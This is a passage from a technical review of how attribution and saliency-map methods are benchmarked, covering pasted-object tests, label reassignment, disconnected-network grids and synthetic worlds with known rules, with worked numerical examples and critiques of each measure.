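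Yang and Kim also describe capping each map's extreme values at the 99th percentile and rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1, at least for display. If the measures use the rescaled maps, the dog's score depends on the rest of the picture. Suppose the dog has a raw average of 2 in two photographs, but the brightest pixel has a raw score of 10 in the first and 4 in the second. After rescaling, the dog gets 0.2 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

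### Two models, one set of images

The model contrast score compares the object classifier with the scene classifier on the same composite images. The object classifier has to find the dog, while the scene classifier can do without it, so a good method should give the dog's region a higher score for the object classifier:

$$\text{MCS} = G(f_{\text{object}}) - G(f_{\text{scene}})$$

If the averages were 0.45 and 0.15, the score would be 0.30. Higher scores are better. An edge detector would score roughly zero because it produces the same map for both models.

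The contrast still depends on the scale of the scores. A method that doubled all its scores would get 0.60 instead of 0.30, though its maps would contain no more information about either model. The two networks can also differ in scale. Doubling the weights and biases in the object classifier's last layer leaves its predicted labels the same but doubles every gradient, so the contrast becomes $0.90 - 0.15 = 0.75$. Rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1 removes both effects, but the dog's score then depends on the scores in the rest of the image.

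Unlike the other methods, TCAV produces one number per concept and no map. Yang and Kim build its "dog" concept from 100 images with a dog and 100 scenes without one, compute a TCAV score for each classifier, and subtract one score from the other to get the contrast. This contrast is in different units from an average over pixels. When they replaced the dog with random concepts, TCAV's contrast was −0.3, so a contrast of zero may also mean something different for TCAV than for the other methods. A larger contrast for TCAV than for Grad-CAM is therefore weak evidence that TCAV is better, for the same reason Yang and Kim give against comparing raw scores.

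### One model, with and without the object

The input dependence rate uses only the scene classifier. It compares the region's score when the dog is there with the score of the same pixels in the original scene. Since the dog hides part of the scene and should be useless to this classifier, Yang and Kim expect the region to score lower with the dog. Over $N$ pairs of images,

$$\text{IDR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\,g(f, x_n^{\text{dog}}) < g(f, x_n^{\text{scene}})\,\big]$$

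where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Yang and Kim call $1 - \text{IDR}$ the false positive rate. Four invented photographs show how the count works:

| What the dog covers | Score with the dog | Score without it | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bed | 0.10 | 0.40 | Correct |
| A curtain | 0.19 | 0.20 | Correct |
| A picture frame | 0.30 | 0.10 | False positive |
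| A bare wall | 0 | 0 | False positive |

The rate is 50%, the same as Yang and Kim measured for randomly placed regions. The last row is unfair to the method because both scores should be zero if the classifier uses neither the wall nor the dog, but the formula requires the score with the dog to be strictly lower. A faithful method can therefore fall short of 100%. The count also gives a near tie over the curtain the same weight as a large difference over the bed.

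Yang and Kim computed the published rates on 100 images. At a rate of 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points either way, so small gaps between methods mean little.

### Two images with nearly the same output

The input independence rate asks for the opposite. If two images get nearly the same output, Yang and Kim expect nearly the same map. They make such a pair by adding a dog to a photograph of a bamboo forest and adjusting the dog's pixels by gradient descent until the model's scores are close to the original ones:

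$$\min_{\delta}\; \| f(x + \delta) - f(x) \|^2 - \eta\, \|\delta\|^2 + R$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the image, and $f$ gives the scores of all the labels. The middle term, with weight $\eta$, rewards large changes, because otherwise the best solution would be to erase the dog. $R$ keeps the pixel values in the valid range and discourages changes outside the dog's outline. In one published example, the squared difference in scores was 0.2 and the dog was still easy to see. The measure is the share of images in which the region's score changes by less than a threshold $t$:

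$$\text{IIR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\frac{|g(f, x_n + \delta_n) - g(f, x_n)|}{g(f, x_n)} < t\right]$$

The model in this test was trained on scenes without pasted objects, according to the package's PyPI page, so it had no chance to learn that dogs are irrelevant.

Suppose the region scores 0.20 in each of three forest images and 0.21, 0.26 and 0.15 after the dog patch is added, which are changes of 5%, 30% and 25%. Yang and Kim set $t$ at 10%, so only the first image passes and the rate is one third. The image whose score fell to 0.15 fails even though its map doesn't highlight the dog. A map with the same positive value at every pixel would pass for every image.

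Yang and Kim chose 10% by looking at maps and finding that, for most methods, people could see a change larger than that in the dog's region. This makes some sense, since they worry that maps mislead people. But it means the threshold is based on what people notice and is unrelated to how much the patch affects the model. In the invented example, a threshold of 4% gives a rate of zero and one of 26% gives two thirds. Yang and Kim also report the average percentage change, which needs no threshold and ranks the methods in roughly the same order. So the choice of 10% affects any statement about how many images a method got wrong, but not the ranking of the methods.

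### Why equal outputs do not make a patch idle

Yang and Kim call the patch "functionally insignificant" because the output hardly changes, but an optimiser can restore the output by making the patch useful. Suppose the forest's score is 10, and bamboo stalks in one region contribute 3 of those points. Pasting an ordinary dog over the stalks lowers the score to 7. The optimiser then changes the dog's fur until the score is back at 10, perhaps by adding vertical green stripes. The dog now contributes the 3 points that the stalks did, so an attribution map that highlights the dog is correct.

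The region's score should stay the same here too, so a good method would still pass, but the tester couldn't call a highlighted dog an error. The region isn't functionally null in the sense of Raskutti and colleagues, because the optimiser has found just one filling that leaves the output unchanged. The tester could fill the region with several other things, such as grass or a piece of another forest, and if the score usually falls to 7, the region matters.

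An idle patch can also make a correct method fail. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if it finds bamboo on the left or right of a photograph, and the photograph has bamboo on both sides. Each side has a Shapley value of one half, relative to a picture without bamboo. Covering the left side with an idle patch that shows a dog leaves the output at 1, but the left side's Shapley value drops to 0 and the right side's rises to 1. Both maps are correct, yet the change counts as a failure under the measure.

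Gradients can change too, because the gradient of a deep network generally differs from image to image, and adding a visible dog changes the image a lot. Yang and Kim argue in an appendix that the patch moves the image at right angles to the gradient, and that the gradient stays fixed because the model does, but this holds for a linear model and not for deep networks in general. If the score were $(v - 0.5)^2$ for a region of brightness $v$, it would be 0.09 at both 0.2 and 0.8, but the slope would be −0.6 at 0.2 and +0.6 at 0.8.

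A failure on this measure shows that the map changed while the output didn't. It is a false positive only if the score rose and the region really makes no difference. The Guided Backpropagation failure is probably a false positive, because the published maps show the dog's outline brightly and the method is known to trace edges. For Integrated Gradients, this is less certain from the number alone.

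### What the 2019 tests found

TCAV and Grad-CAM scored highest on the contrast between the object and scene classifiers, measured over 10,000 images. Varying the size and position of the objects made little difference to the scores. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient had the best input dependence rates, and they also did better on input independence. For most of the other methods, including Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input, adding the patch changed the region's score by more than 10% in over 80% of the images. TCAV was tested only on the model contrast.

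The plain gradient did well in both comparisons between images but poorly in the comparison between models. Yang and Kim conclude that their measures capture different mistakes and that the choice of method should depend on which mistake would do the most harm. They also note that the gradient needs the least computation of the methods, and that several of the others require computing it too.

Part of the gradient's success may come from noise. The average of a noisy map over a few thousand pixels hardly changes when a dog is added to the image, which would help on input independence, just as noise helps on the randomisation checks. Noise can't explain the gradient's input dependence result, because pure noise would score about 50% on that test.

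Some methods, such as Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, multiply their scores by the pixel values. Yang and Kim question this common practice because a clearly visible dog will tend to show up in the product whether or not the model responds to it.

### How common the dog is

The object and scene classifiers are extreme cases. Yang and Kim created intermediate ones by varying the share of scene classes with added dogs, called the commonality, $k$. At $k = 0.1$, only bamboo forests have dogs, so a dog is enough to identify the class. At $k = 1$, every scene class has dogs, so a dog doesn't help identify the class. They trained one scene classifier for each of ten values of $k$, then measured how well it recognised bamboo forests with and without the dog.

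The last two columns of the table are original calculations, explained below, and not results from the paper.

| $k$ | Accuracy with the dog | Accuracy without it | Drop (points) | Mutual information (bits) | Information from seeing a dog (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97% | 78% | 19 | 0.47 | 3.32 |
| 0.2 | 98% | 77% | 21 | 0.72 | 2.32 |
| 0.3 | 96% | 81% | 15 | 0.88 | 1.74 |
| 0.4 | 95% | 75% | 20 | 0.97 | 1.32 |
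| 0.5 | 96% | 78% | 18 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 95% | 81% | 14 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| 0.7 | 92% | 93% | −1 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| 0.8 | 93% | 93% | 0 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 92% | 93% | −1 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 1.0 | 95% | 93% | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Yang and Kim expected the dog's importance to decrease as $k$ increases. The drop in accuracy stays between 14 and 21 points up to $k = 0.6$ and is close to zero from 0.7 onwards. Each value of $k$ has only one model, so the differences within each group could easily be chance. The experiment therefore produced two levels of importance rather than ten.

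The design of the removal test may explain part of this. If every bamboo forest in the training set has a dog, a missing dog is conclusive evidence against "bamboo forest", equally at $k = 0.1$ and $k = 0.9$. The test measures how removing the dog changes the classifier's output, while the attribution map is supposed to score a dog that is present.

The sudden change between 0.6 and 0.7 may depend on which scene was next to receive dogs. If the classifier tends to confuse bamboo forests with one other leafy scene, a dog helps tell the two apart only until that scene also has dogs, even if many other scenes still have none. The published figures can't confirm this, but testers could check it by adding dogs to the scenes in a different order.

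### Importance in bits

Even on paper, whether importance falls with $k$ depends on the definition. Let $D$ record whether there is a dog, and let $Y$ be the label, with ten equally frequent classes and a dog in every image of the chosen ones. The label then determines $D$, so the mutual information is the uncertainty about $D$ itself, the binary entropy of $k$:

$$I(D; Y) = k \log_2 \frac{1}{k} + (1 - k)\log_2 \frac{1}{1-k}$$

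The mutual information is 0.47 bits at $k = 0.1$, rises to 1 bit at $k = 0.5$, and falls to 0 at $k = 1$. By this measure, a dog is most important when it appears in half of the scenes. A dog that appears in nine scenes is as important as one that appears in a single scene, because mutual information is an average over all images. At $k = 0.1$, a dog is very informative but rare, while at $k = 0.9$ a dog gives little information, but the rare image without one identifies the scene.

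Someone looking at a saliency map of an image with a dog has a narrower interest: how much did this dog narrow down the answer? Seeing it cuts ten equally likely scenes to $10k$, which gives

$$\log_2 10 - \log_2 (10k) = \log_2 \frac{1}{k}$$

This is 3.32 bits at $k = 0.1$, 1 bit at $k = 0.5$ and 0 bits at $k = 1$. Only this quantity falls steadily, as Yang and Kim expected. Both quantities concern the label and don't account for the rest of the picture. Someone who can already recognise a bamboo forest from the bamboo learns almost nothing from the dog, so the dog's conditional information is near zero at any $k$.

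The choice affects how Yang and Kim grade the methods. For each method, they subtract the dog's score in the model with $k = 1$ from its score in each of the other models, and correlate those differences with the drop in accuracy. A correlation does not depend on a method's scale, so this comparison is fairer than the raw contrast. TCAV had the highest correlation, closely followed by Grad-CAM. The other methods changed much less from model to model, and Guided Backpropagation kept showing the dog's edges at every $k$.

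But the drop, which is the standard here, is nearly a step. Using the rounded figures in the table, scores that were high up to 0.6 and zero afterwards would have a correlation of 0.97 with the drop. Scores that fell in a straight line would get 0.87, scores equal to the information from seeing a dog 0.77, and scores equal to the mutual information 0.41. So a method that tracked the narrowing-down perfectly would correlate less well with the drop than one that treated dogs as either important or not. High correlations for TCAV and Grad-CAM are therefore good evidence that they separate models that rely on the dog from models that don't, but poor evidence that either method can grade importance finely.

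### Whether the model uses the dog at all

Zhou, Booth and colleagues object to inferring what a model relies on from what is predictive in the data. Even if a dog predicts the scene, a classifier could rely on the background alone, which also predicts it. The benchmark would then penalise a correct low score for the dog.

The accuracy figures largely resolve this for the lower values of $k$. A classifier that used only the background wouldn't lose 19 points when the dog is removed. The strangeness of the altered images probably isn't the cause either, because the classifier at $k = 1$ had never seen a scene without a dog, yet it lost only 2 points when the dog was removed. The classifiers trained at lower $k$ must have been using the dog, its absence, or both.

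From $k = 0.7$ to 0.9, however, the objection holds. The dog still carries some information about the label, but removing it makes no measurable difference, so the classifier may well use only the background. Yang and Kim were therefore right to grade methods against the measured drop rather than against $k$.

The objection also applies to some extent to individual images at lower $k$. At $k = 0.1$, the classifier recognised 78% of the bamboo forests without a dog. In many of those it may not have needed the dog, though the dog may still have raised the score. Yang and Kim average each method's scores over all correctly classified images, which mixes images where the classifier needed the dog with images where it didn't. Scoring only the images that the classifier gets wrong without the dog would give a cleaner test.

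### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later work supports some of these findings, though none of the studies below repeats the three measures. The closest is *Feature salience*, which compares models much as the model contrast score does. It trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of a dataset. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each did, and in the third, none did. The networks trained on the first version used the watermark. Their AUROC, a measure of how well a classifier separates two classes, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where the watermark was equally common in cats and dogs.

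Five attribution methods gave the watermarked area nearly the same relative score whether the watermark had been tied to the class or balanced during training. The area scored about twice the image's average when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The watermark's presence explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in this relative score, depending on the method, while the difference in training explained at most 3%. The methods were Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, Deconvolution (a forerunner of Guided Backpropagation) and two versions of LRP, so the result agrees with the weak contrast that Yang and Kim found for Integrated Gradients. The study left out Grad-CAM, TCAV and the plain gradient, so its result doesn't cover the methods that did best in Yang and Kim's tests.

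*Feature salience* also supports the warning about multiplying by pixel values. The researchers inverted the colour code so that bright pixels had low numbers, which left the information in the pictures unchanged. Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP then switched from giving the watermark more than its usual share of the map to giving it less, and Integrated Gradients did the same for two of the three kinds of training data.

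The study is less conclusive about false positives. A network trained on balanced watermarks may use them as suppressors, and even a network that has never seen a watermark may react to its edges. The researchers judged the scores by whether the watermark was informative about the class, and didn't measure how much it changed the output for each image. The maps clearly fail to distinguish the networks, but some of the high scores may be faithful.

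The plain gradient's good results don't carry over to every measure. In *Playing the network backward*, it scored 0.56 on the pointing game, against 0.64 for Integrated Gradients and 0.79 for SmoothGrad, and it also trailed both on the other two localisation measures. Agreement with a box around an object tests plausibility, so these results don't directly contradict the earlier ones. But someone who picked the gradient for its input dependence rate would get a very different impression of it from the newer table.

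Grad-CAM's lead also varies between datasets. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) tested attribution methods on three satellite image datasets. On one measure, Grad-CAM did best of the methods on two datasets, and Occlusion, which hides one patch at a time, did best on the third. On two of the three, a random map beat every method, so that measure may not be a good test of any of them.

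All of Yang and Kim's measures also focus on false positives, and a method may avoid these while still missing inputs that matter. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, built datasets from logical rules, so they knew which inputs each answer required. Every saliency method they analysed missed some necessary information in at least some scenarios.

### From pasted dogs to ordinary photographs

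Yang and Kim treat their benchmark as an easy test. They argue that a method that fails it is likely to fail on harder images too, but they make no claims about methods that pass.

The caution about passing the test is right because the pasted dogs are so large. Even a 7 × 7 Grad-CAM grid would cover one with two or three cells in each direction. A grid that coarse can tell a dog from the bedroom around it, but it would be far too coarse for a small cross in the corner of an X-ray. In ordinary photographs, useful and useless features also overlap, as when a model relies on the texture of a bedspread but ignores its colour. No outline separates the texture from the colour, so a region's average score can't test whether a method has distinguished them.

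The claim that a method which fails on composite images will also fail on ordinary photographs is more doubtful, because images don't differ along a single scale of difficulty, as weights do. A composite is easier in that it has only one object to consider, but it also has sharp cut-out edges and odd combinations that ordinary photographs lack. A method that fails because of those edges might do better on ordinary photographs.

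Guided Backpropagation, for example, failed the earlier randomisation checks but succeeded on Yona and Greenfeld's images. Gevaert and colleagues compared attribution methods on eight datasets and found that results on one dataset don't necessarily hold on others. They left out Yang and Kim's measures because these are tied to a particular dataset. That is true of the model contrast score and the input dependence rate, but testers can compute the input independence rate for any model whose gradients they can access.

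One clear failure refutes the claim that a method works on all images. Predicting further failures requires an explanation of why the method failed. If Gradient × Input highlights the dog because the dog's pixels have large values, it will probably also highlight a bright window in a real bedroom. A tester can check this explanation by darkening the dog without changing the classifier's output and seeing whether the dog's attribution score falls.

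## Cases built so that a feature must be used or cannot be used

In the pasted-object tests, Yang and Kim controlled the data but had to measure afterwards whether the classifier used the dog. Other testers build cases in which part of the answer is certain. They scramble the labels so that no model can be accurate without a particular feature, disconnect a feature from the output, or design a small world whose rules they know completely.

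### A planted feature that the model may not need

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) used a planted feature, one that the tester adds to the data so that its relation to the label is known. They placed every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest, and trained a small network to tell the animals apart. When they showed it skies and forests without animals, it still gave the matching label 97% of the time. They concluded that an ideal attribution map should mark the background and not the animal.

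The network had clearly learned to use the background, but it may also have used the animals. The 97% shows only that the background is enough for the right answer. Zhou, Booth and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it did well on the backgrounds alone, on the animals alone and on both together. Like the classifier that answers "bedroom" for either a bed or a pillow, their model could use either feature, so a map that marks the dog could be correct.

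Another weakness of the comparison with the supposed ground truth was that, for one of the two masks, it largely compared each method with its own output. Adebayo and colleagues tested 15 attribution methods against both masks. The first mask gives all the importance to the background. The second multiplies the first by the method's own map of the empty background. Every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against the second mask on the structural similarity index, where 1 means identical. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, got the best score on the second mask (0.98) but only 0.075 on the first.

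### Labels that only the planted feature can predict

Zhou and colleagues prevent a model from relying on the original content of photographs by making that content nearly useless for predicting the label. They start with photographs of two similar bird species. They keep each photograph's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, a step they call label reassignment. Then they add a feature that depends on the new label, such as a watermark on every photograph whose new label is positive.

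Suppose a model recognises every bird perfectly but ignores the watermark. It answers with the old label on a share $q$ of the photographs and with the opposite label on the rest. The old label matches the new one with probability $r$, so the model's expected accuracy is

$$q\,r + (1-q)(1-r) \le \max(r,\,1-r)$$

The left side is a weighted average of $r$ and $1-r$, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. A model that is less sure about the birds can't exceed this ceiling either. The ceiling is 80% at $r = 0.8$ and 50% at $r = 0.5$, where the old labels don't help predict the new ones. A model whose expected accuracy is above the ceiling must be using the planted feature. The tester has to measure accuracy on new photographs, because a large network can memorise random labels for its training photographs.

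A model can also beat the ceiling by luck on a small test set. Zhou and colleagues had 100 test photographs per species, or 200 for each pair. At $r = 0.5$, the chance that a model that ignores the planted feature gets at least $n$ of them right is

$$\sum_{k=n}^{200} \binom{200}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{200}$$

| Correct out of 200 | Accuracy | Chance without using the planted feature |
|---|---|---|
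| 110 | 55% | About 9% |
| 120 | 60% | About 0.3% |
| 190 | 95% | About $1.5 \times 10^{-44}$ |

An accuracy of 60% would be convincing for one model but not for the best of many, because among 100 independent models that ignore the feature, the chance that at least one reaches 60% is about 25%. Luck is not a serious explanation for an accuracy of 95%, however many models the tester trains.

This guarantee applies to the trained model as well as the data. No function of the other pixels could reproduce the model's answers, so the planted region is not "globally null" in the terms of Raskutti and colleagues. However, the guarantee covers the region as a whole, and doesn't show which of its pixels matter or how much they matter in a given photograph.

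### Where a missing watermark counts as evidence

Suppose positive photographs have a watermark along the top edge and negative ones have it along the bottom. A model can classify every photograph correctly by checking only whether the top edge has a watermark. For a negative photograph, a correct attribution map of this model marks the empty top edge, not the watermark at the bottom. A tester who expects the map to mark the watermark would give this correct map a score of zero.

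Zhou and colleagues avoid this mistake with the joint effective region, which contains all parts of the input that any of the tester's manipulations could have altered, for any class. If $q(m, x)$ is photograph $x$ after manipulation $m$, the region is

$$\phi_\cup(x) = \bigcup_m \{\, i : [q(m,x)]_i \ne x_i \,\}$$

In the example, the region contains both edges in every photograph. If only positive photographs get a watermark, the region is where the watermark would go, even in negative photographs. Zhou and colleagues point out that Yang and Kim, as well as Adebayo and colleagues, counted only the manipulation applied to the class in question, so their tests could reject correct maps.

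The wider region makes the test more lenient, because a map that marks the bottom edge passes even if the model uses only the top edge. To catch that error, the tester would have to add or remove watermarks at each edge separately and see which changes affect the model.

### What the saliency maps found

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 models at $r = 0.5$, each with a random pair of similar species and one of five manipulations of the positive photographs: blurring the periphery, dimming the centre, shifting the hue of a vertical stripe, adding noise to a stripe, or adding a watermark. The comparison included only the 70% of models that exceeded 95% accuracy. For each map, they calculated the share of the total absolute score inside the joint effective region and expected it to be close to 100%.

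None of the five methods (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently came close to the expected 100%. SHAP did best: on average, it put 69% of its score in regions that covered 40% of the image. A uniform map, which carries no information, would have put 40% there, so SHAP's result was a little less than halfway between that and the expected one. Its success also depended heavily on the type of manipulation.

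The maps usually did better when a watermark was present than when it was missing. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the models detect the watermark and predict "negative" by default. LIME can easily hide a watermark but can't easily create one. Users may therefore be misled about why a model gave a negative answer.

The expected 100% is better justified for some manipulations than for others. If the centre of a photograph is dark, the tester may have dimmed it or the bird may be black, and the brightness of the edges helps to tell which. The edges lie outside the manipulated region and are unrelated to the new label, but a model can use them as suppressor variables, so a map that marks them may be right. A watermark is recognisable without its surroundings, so the expected 100% is easier to justify there.

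Zhou and colleagues also varied how visible the manipulations were, such as the font size of the watermark. They reasoned that a good map should highlight faint and obvious artefacts equally well if the model relies on both. Most methods showed no consistent trend with visibility. SHAP did better on larger watermarks, which is unfortunate because people need the most help with faint ones.

For $r$ above 0.5, the old labels keep some of their value, and a model may use both the bird and the planted feature. Zhou and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the credit for the model's accuracy $p$. With neither source, accuracy is 50%. The planted feature alone gives $p$, and the rest of the photograph alone gives at most $r$. The planted feature's share of the credit is therefore at least

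$$\frac{2p - r - 0.5}{2p - 1}$$

For a perfect model this is $1.5 - r$, which is 100% at $r = 0.5$, 70% at $r = 0.8$ and 50% at $r = 1$. In 120 more models, SHAP's share fell as expected for watermarks but showed no such trend for the other manipulations. The missing trend is weaker evidence against SHAP than the results at $r = 0.5$, because the formula divides credit for accuracy over a whole dataset, while SHAP divides the output for one photograph.

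### Planted words

The same procedure works on text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Their model used attention, which gives each word a weight and combines the words' internal representations in those proportions. People often read the weights as importance scores. The model got over 97% of the labels right, which it could do only by using the articles. Yet the articles received 8.6% of the attention, hardly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

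The result varied between training runs, and the articles' share averaged 10.3% over 11 runs. In a harder version, the articles in one half of each review followed the label, and those in the other half were chosen at random. When the informative half came second, the informative articles got 12.0% of the attention on average, and the random ones got 12.6%, calculated by subtraction.

A likely reason is that the network reads the whole sentence in both directions before it applies attention. By then, the representation of "beer" can already encode that the previous word was "the". The weights correctly show which positions the network collected information from, but not which words that information came from.

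Rationale models did much better in the simple version. In these models, one component selects a few words and another predicts the label from those words alone. Nearly all selected the articles almost perfectly. In the harder version, they sometimes missed informative articles and selected useless ones, especially when trained by reinforcement learning. The design guarantees that the prediction depends only on the selected words, but not that every selected word matters.

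In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names in film reviews and trained the language model GPT-2 to classify the reviews as positive or negative. One actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. They didn't change the other labels, so accuracy couldn't prove that the model used the names. To test this, they swapped the names in about 10,000 test reviews and changed nothing else in the text.

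| Review | Accuracy with the original name | With the "positive" actor | With the "negative" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% | 33.4% | 87.4% |

The misleading name lowered accuracy by 33 points on average, although the planted names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews. When 1% of the reviews contained them, the model misclassified every test review that named the misleading actor. Accuracy still fell by 4 points when the names were in 0.1% of the reviews and an actor appeared in the matching class only 80% of the time.

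This is good evidence that the model uses the names in general, but not that the name determines its prediction for every review. More than half of the positive reviews were still classified correctly with the "negative" actor. A tester should therefore swap the name in each review and compare the map with the effect on that review's score.

Eshuijs and colleagues also looked inside the model and found a few attention heads, units that move information between words, that focus on the actors' names and push the output towards a label. Copying the activity of these heads and an early layer from a review with the "negative" actor into one with a random name reproduced 57% of the effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones. They built an attribution method on this finding and report that it detects shortcuts effectively. They designed it around the mechanism they had found for planted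 names, so a shortcut that works differently would be a harder test.

Attention can be informative once we learn how to interpret it. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) treat each head's weights separately and use deletion experiments to learn which heads are reliable. Their method performs as well as approaches that delete words many times, with much less computation, whereas averaging the heads is unreliable. They measure correctness by the effect of deletion, so their method depends on the same assumptions as removal tests.

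### Cutting the connection

A tester can also make a feature useless by changing the network instead of the data. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, by Rao, Böhle and Schiele, starts from an existing test that arranges four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid and computes an attribution map for the class of one of them. The map is supposed to mark only that photograph. But the network processes the whole grid, so if two of the photographs show different breeds of dog, the features of one may raise the score for the other's breed, and a map that marks both could be correct.

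Their alternative, DiFull, runs each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gives each its own final classification stage. The score for the top-left photograph then depends only on that photograph, which is equivalent to setting every connection from the other three to zero. The other three are globally null because the score stays the same whatever pictures the tester puts in their place. Random pasting and high accuracy cannot establish that a photograph is globally null.

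Blacking out the other photographs would make a weaker test, since a network can react to black squares. Rao and colleagues also put pictures of the same class in the top-left and bottom-right corners, to detect methods that highlight anything resembling the class. They score each map by the share of its positive attribution that falls in the correct quarter, so a map that spreads attribution evenly scores 25%.

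The extended study, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), found near-perfect results for the gradient, Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input and LRP. Occlusion also did well. Grad-CAM often marked both pictures of the repeated class because it applies each activation map's weight across the whole grid, including places with no connection to the score. RISE, which covers the image with random masks, did poorly because pixels that happened to share a mask with the important ones also got credit.

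These are definite errors, because the network cannot have used the other picture. Passing the test is much less impressive. The gradient with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero by definition, so gradient methods can hardly fail. Even Guided Backpropagation, whose maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights, passes easily. A method that marked one random pixel in the correct quarter would get a perfect score, since the test doesn't measure importance within that quarter.

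The altered network also differs from the networks people want to explain. In the original grid test, where the network could combine information from all four photographs, most of the gradient-based methods scattered positive scores almost evenly over the grid when applied to the input pixels, and nobody knows how much of that scatter was wrong. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull is a constructed setting and offer a compromise, DiPart, which keeps the separate final stages but lets information cross the borders between photographs in the convolutional layers. The methods scored similarly on it, but the guarantee is lost wherever information can cross a border.

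They also found that some differences between methods came from the layers people apply them to. Grad-CAM usually explains only the network's last stage, while Integrated Gradients explains the whole network. In the original grid test, Integrated Gradients did about as well as Grad-CAM when applied to the same late layer.

### Worlds with known rules

DiFull shows which regions can't matter but not how the relevant ones combine. Kim and colleagues address this with SMERF, a set of synthetic 64 × 64-pixel images. Each has a black background and may contain a white letter A or B, a large box and a small box, at random positions, which gives twelve combinations. A simple rule might be "answer 1 if the large box is there". A more complex one uses the large box if the small box is present and the letter otherwise.

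They trained a network for each rule and checked its accuracy on new images of every combination the rule covers. Many pairs of combinations differ by just one object, so near-perfect accuracy on all of them shows which objects change the network's answer. This is much stronger evidence than high accuracy on ordinary data, where the decisive combinations may be rare or missing.

Under the simple rules, most methods put over half of their score on the relevant object on average, but the gradient, SmoothGrad, Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation did not. Extra objects drew part of the score away from the relevant one even when the rule ignored them. Under the complex rules, all methods did worse. Only one version of LRP, on one rule, kept more than half of its score on the right objects in every combination tested. Integrated Gradients highlighted nearly every object, so a user couldn't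 work out the rule from its maps. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, the worst cases got even worse.

Highlighting some of these objects may not be an error. If Integrated Gradients marks a letter that the rule ignores, the network's output must respond to the letter somewhere between the baseline and the image, though not enough to change the final answer. Kim and colleagues verified which objects decide the label, but that does not show that the other objects never affect the score.

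Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *AttributionLab* that designing the data is not enough to control which features a network uses. In one of their experiments, a network reached 100% training accuracy on images with informative objects in the centre and at the edge, but used only those at the edge. The researchers therefore set the weights by hand. Their main network receives an image with several coloured patches and finds the colour that covers the most pixels.

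Its building block is the ReLU, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$. For whole numbers, the following expression is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise:

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

Subtracting $I_{>N}$ from $I_{>N-1}$ gives a detector for exactly the number $N$. Three such detectors, for the red, green and blue values, recognise one colour:

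$$C(r,g,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

This is 1 only if all three values match. Later layers count the matches, so each pixel of a patch matters equally. One version has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, comparable to a small trained network.

Integrated Gradients passed the test only when its baseline was the true background colour, a very dark grey (20 out of 255 in each channel). It failed with the usual black baseline. LIME's result depended on the program that divided the image into regions, and one version of SHAP found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. The failure with black is partly a matter of definition, since a score can be correct for its own baseline, but it is still a useful warning because few users would expect the difference between black and almost black to matter.

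Zhang and colleagues also used the hand-built network to test the removal tests themselves. They compared each test's ranking of attribution methods with the ranking from the known answer. The rank correlation was 0.42 for insertion and 0.61 for deletion. They then added connections that react unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might react to unusual images, and the correlation fell to 0.02 for insertion and 0.47 for deletion. This is direct evidence that unnatural images can make a removal test rank methods wrongly. It doesn't show how large the effect is in a trained network, because Zhang and colleagues designed the reaction themselves.

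### Benchmarks from 2026

Domeniconi and colleagues drew circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on crowded backgrounds from the "Where's Waldo?" picture books. The shapes vary in colour, size, rotation and position, and all six classes share the same backgrounds. Their networks reached about 99% accuracy on test images with new backgrounds. A network that ignored the shapes would average only one in six correct, so these networks must have used them.

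The reverse claim, that any score on the background is an error, is an assumption. Domeniconi and colleagues infer it from the design and the high accuracy, without testing whether changing the backgrounds changes the output. It is especially doubtful for the empty shapes. An empty circle differs from a filled one only inside the line, where the background shows through, so a network has to use that area to tell them apart. If the answer key covers only the drawn line, it penalises a map that correctly highlights the inside. The joint effective region would include the inside, since a filled circle would have covered it.

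They use the dataset mainly to judge other evaluation measures. Their own measure, ARCC, combines a removal test with two other properties of a map. It matched the answer key most closely, and the widely used Average Drop matched it least closely. On a second synthetic dataset, the removal test alone did about as well as ARCC.

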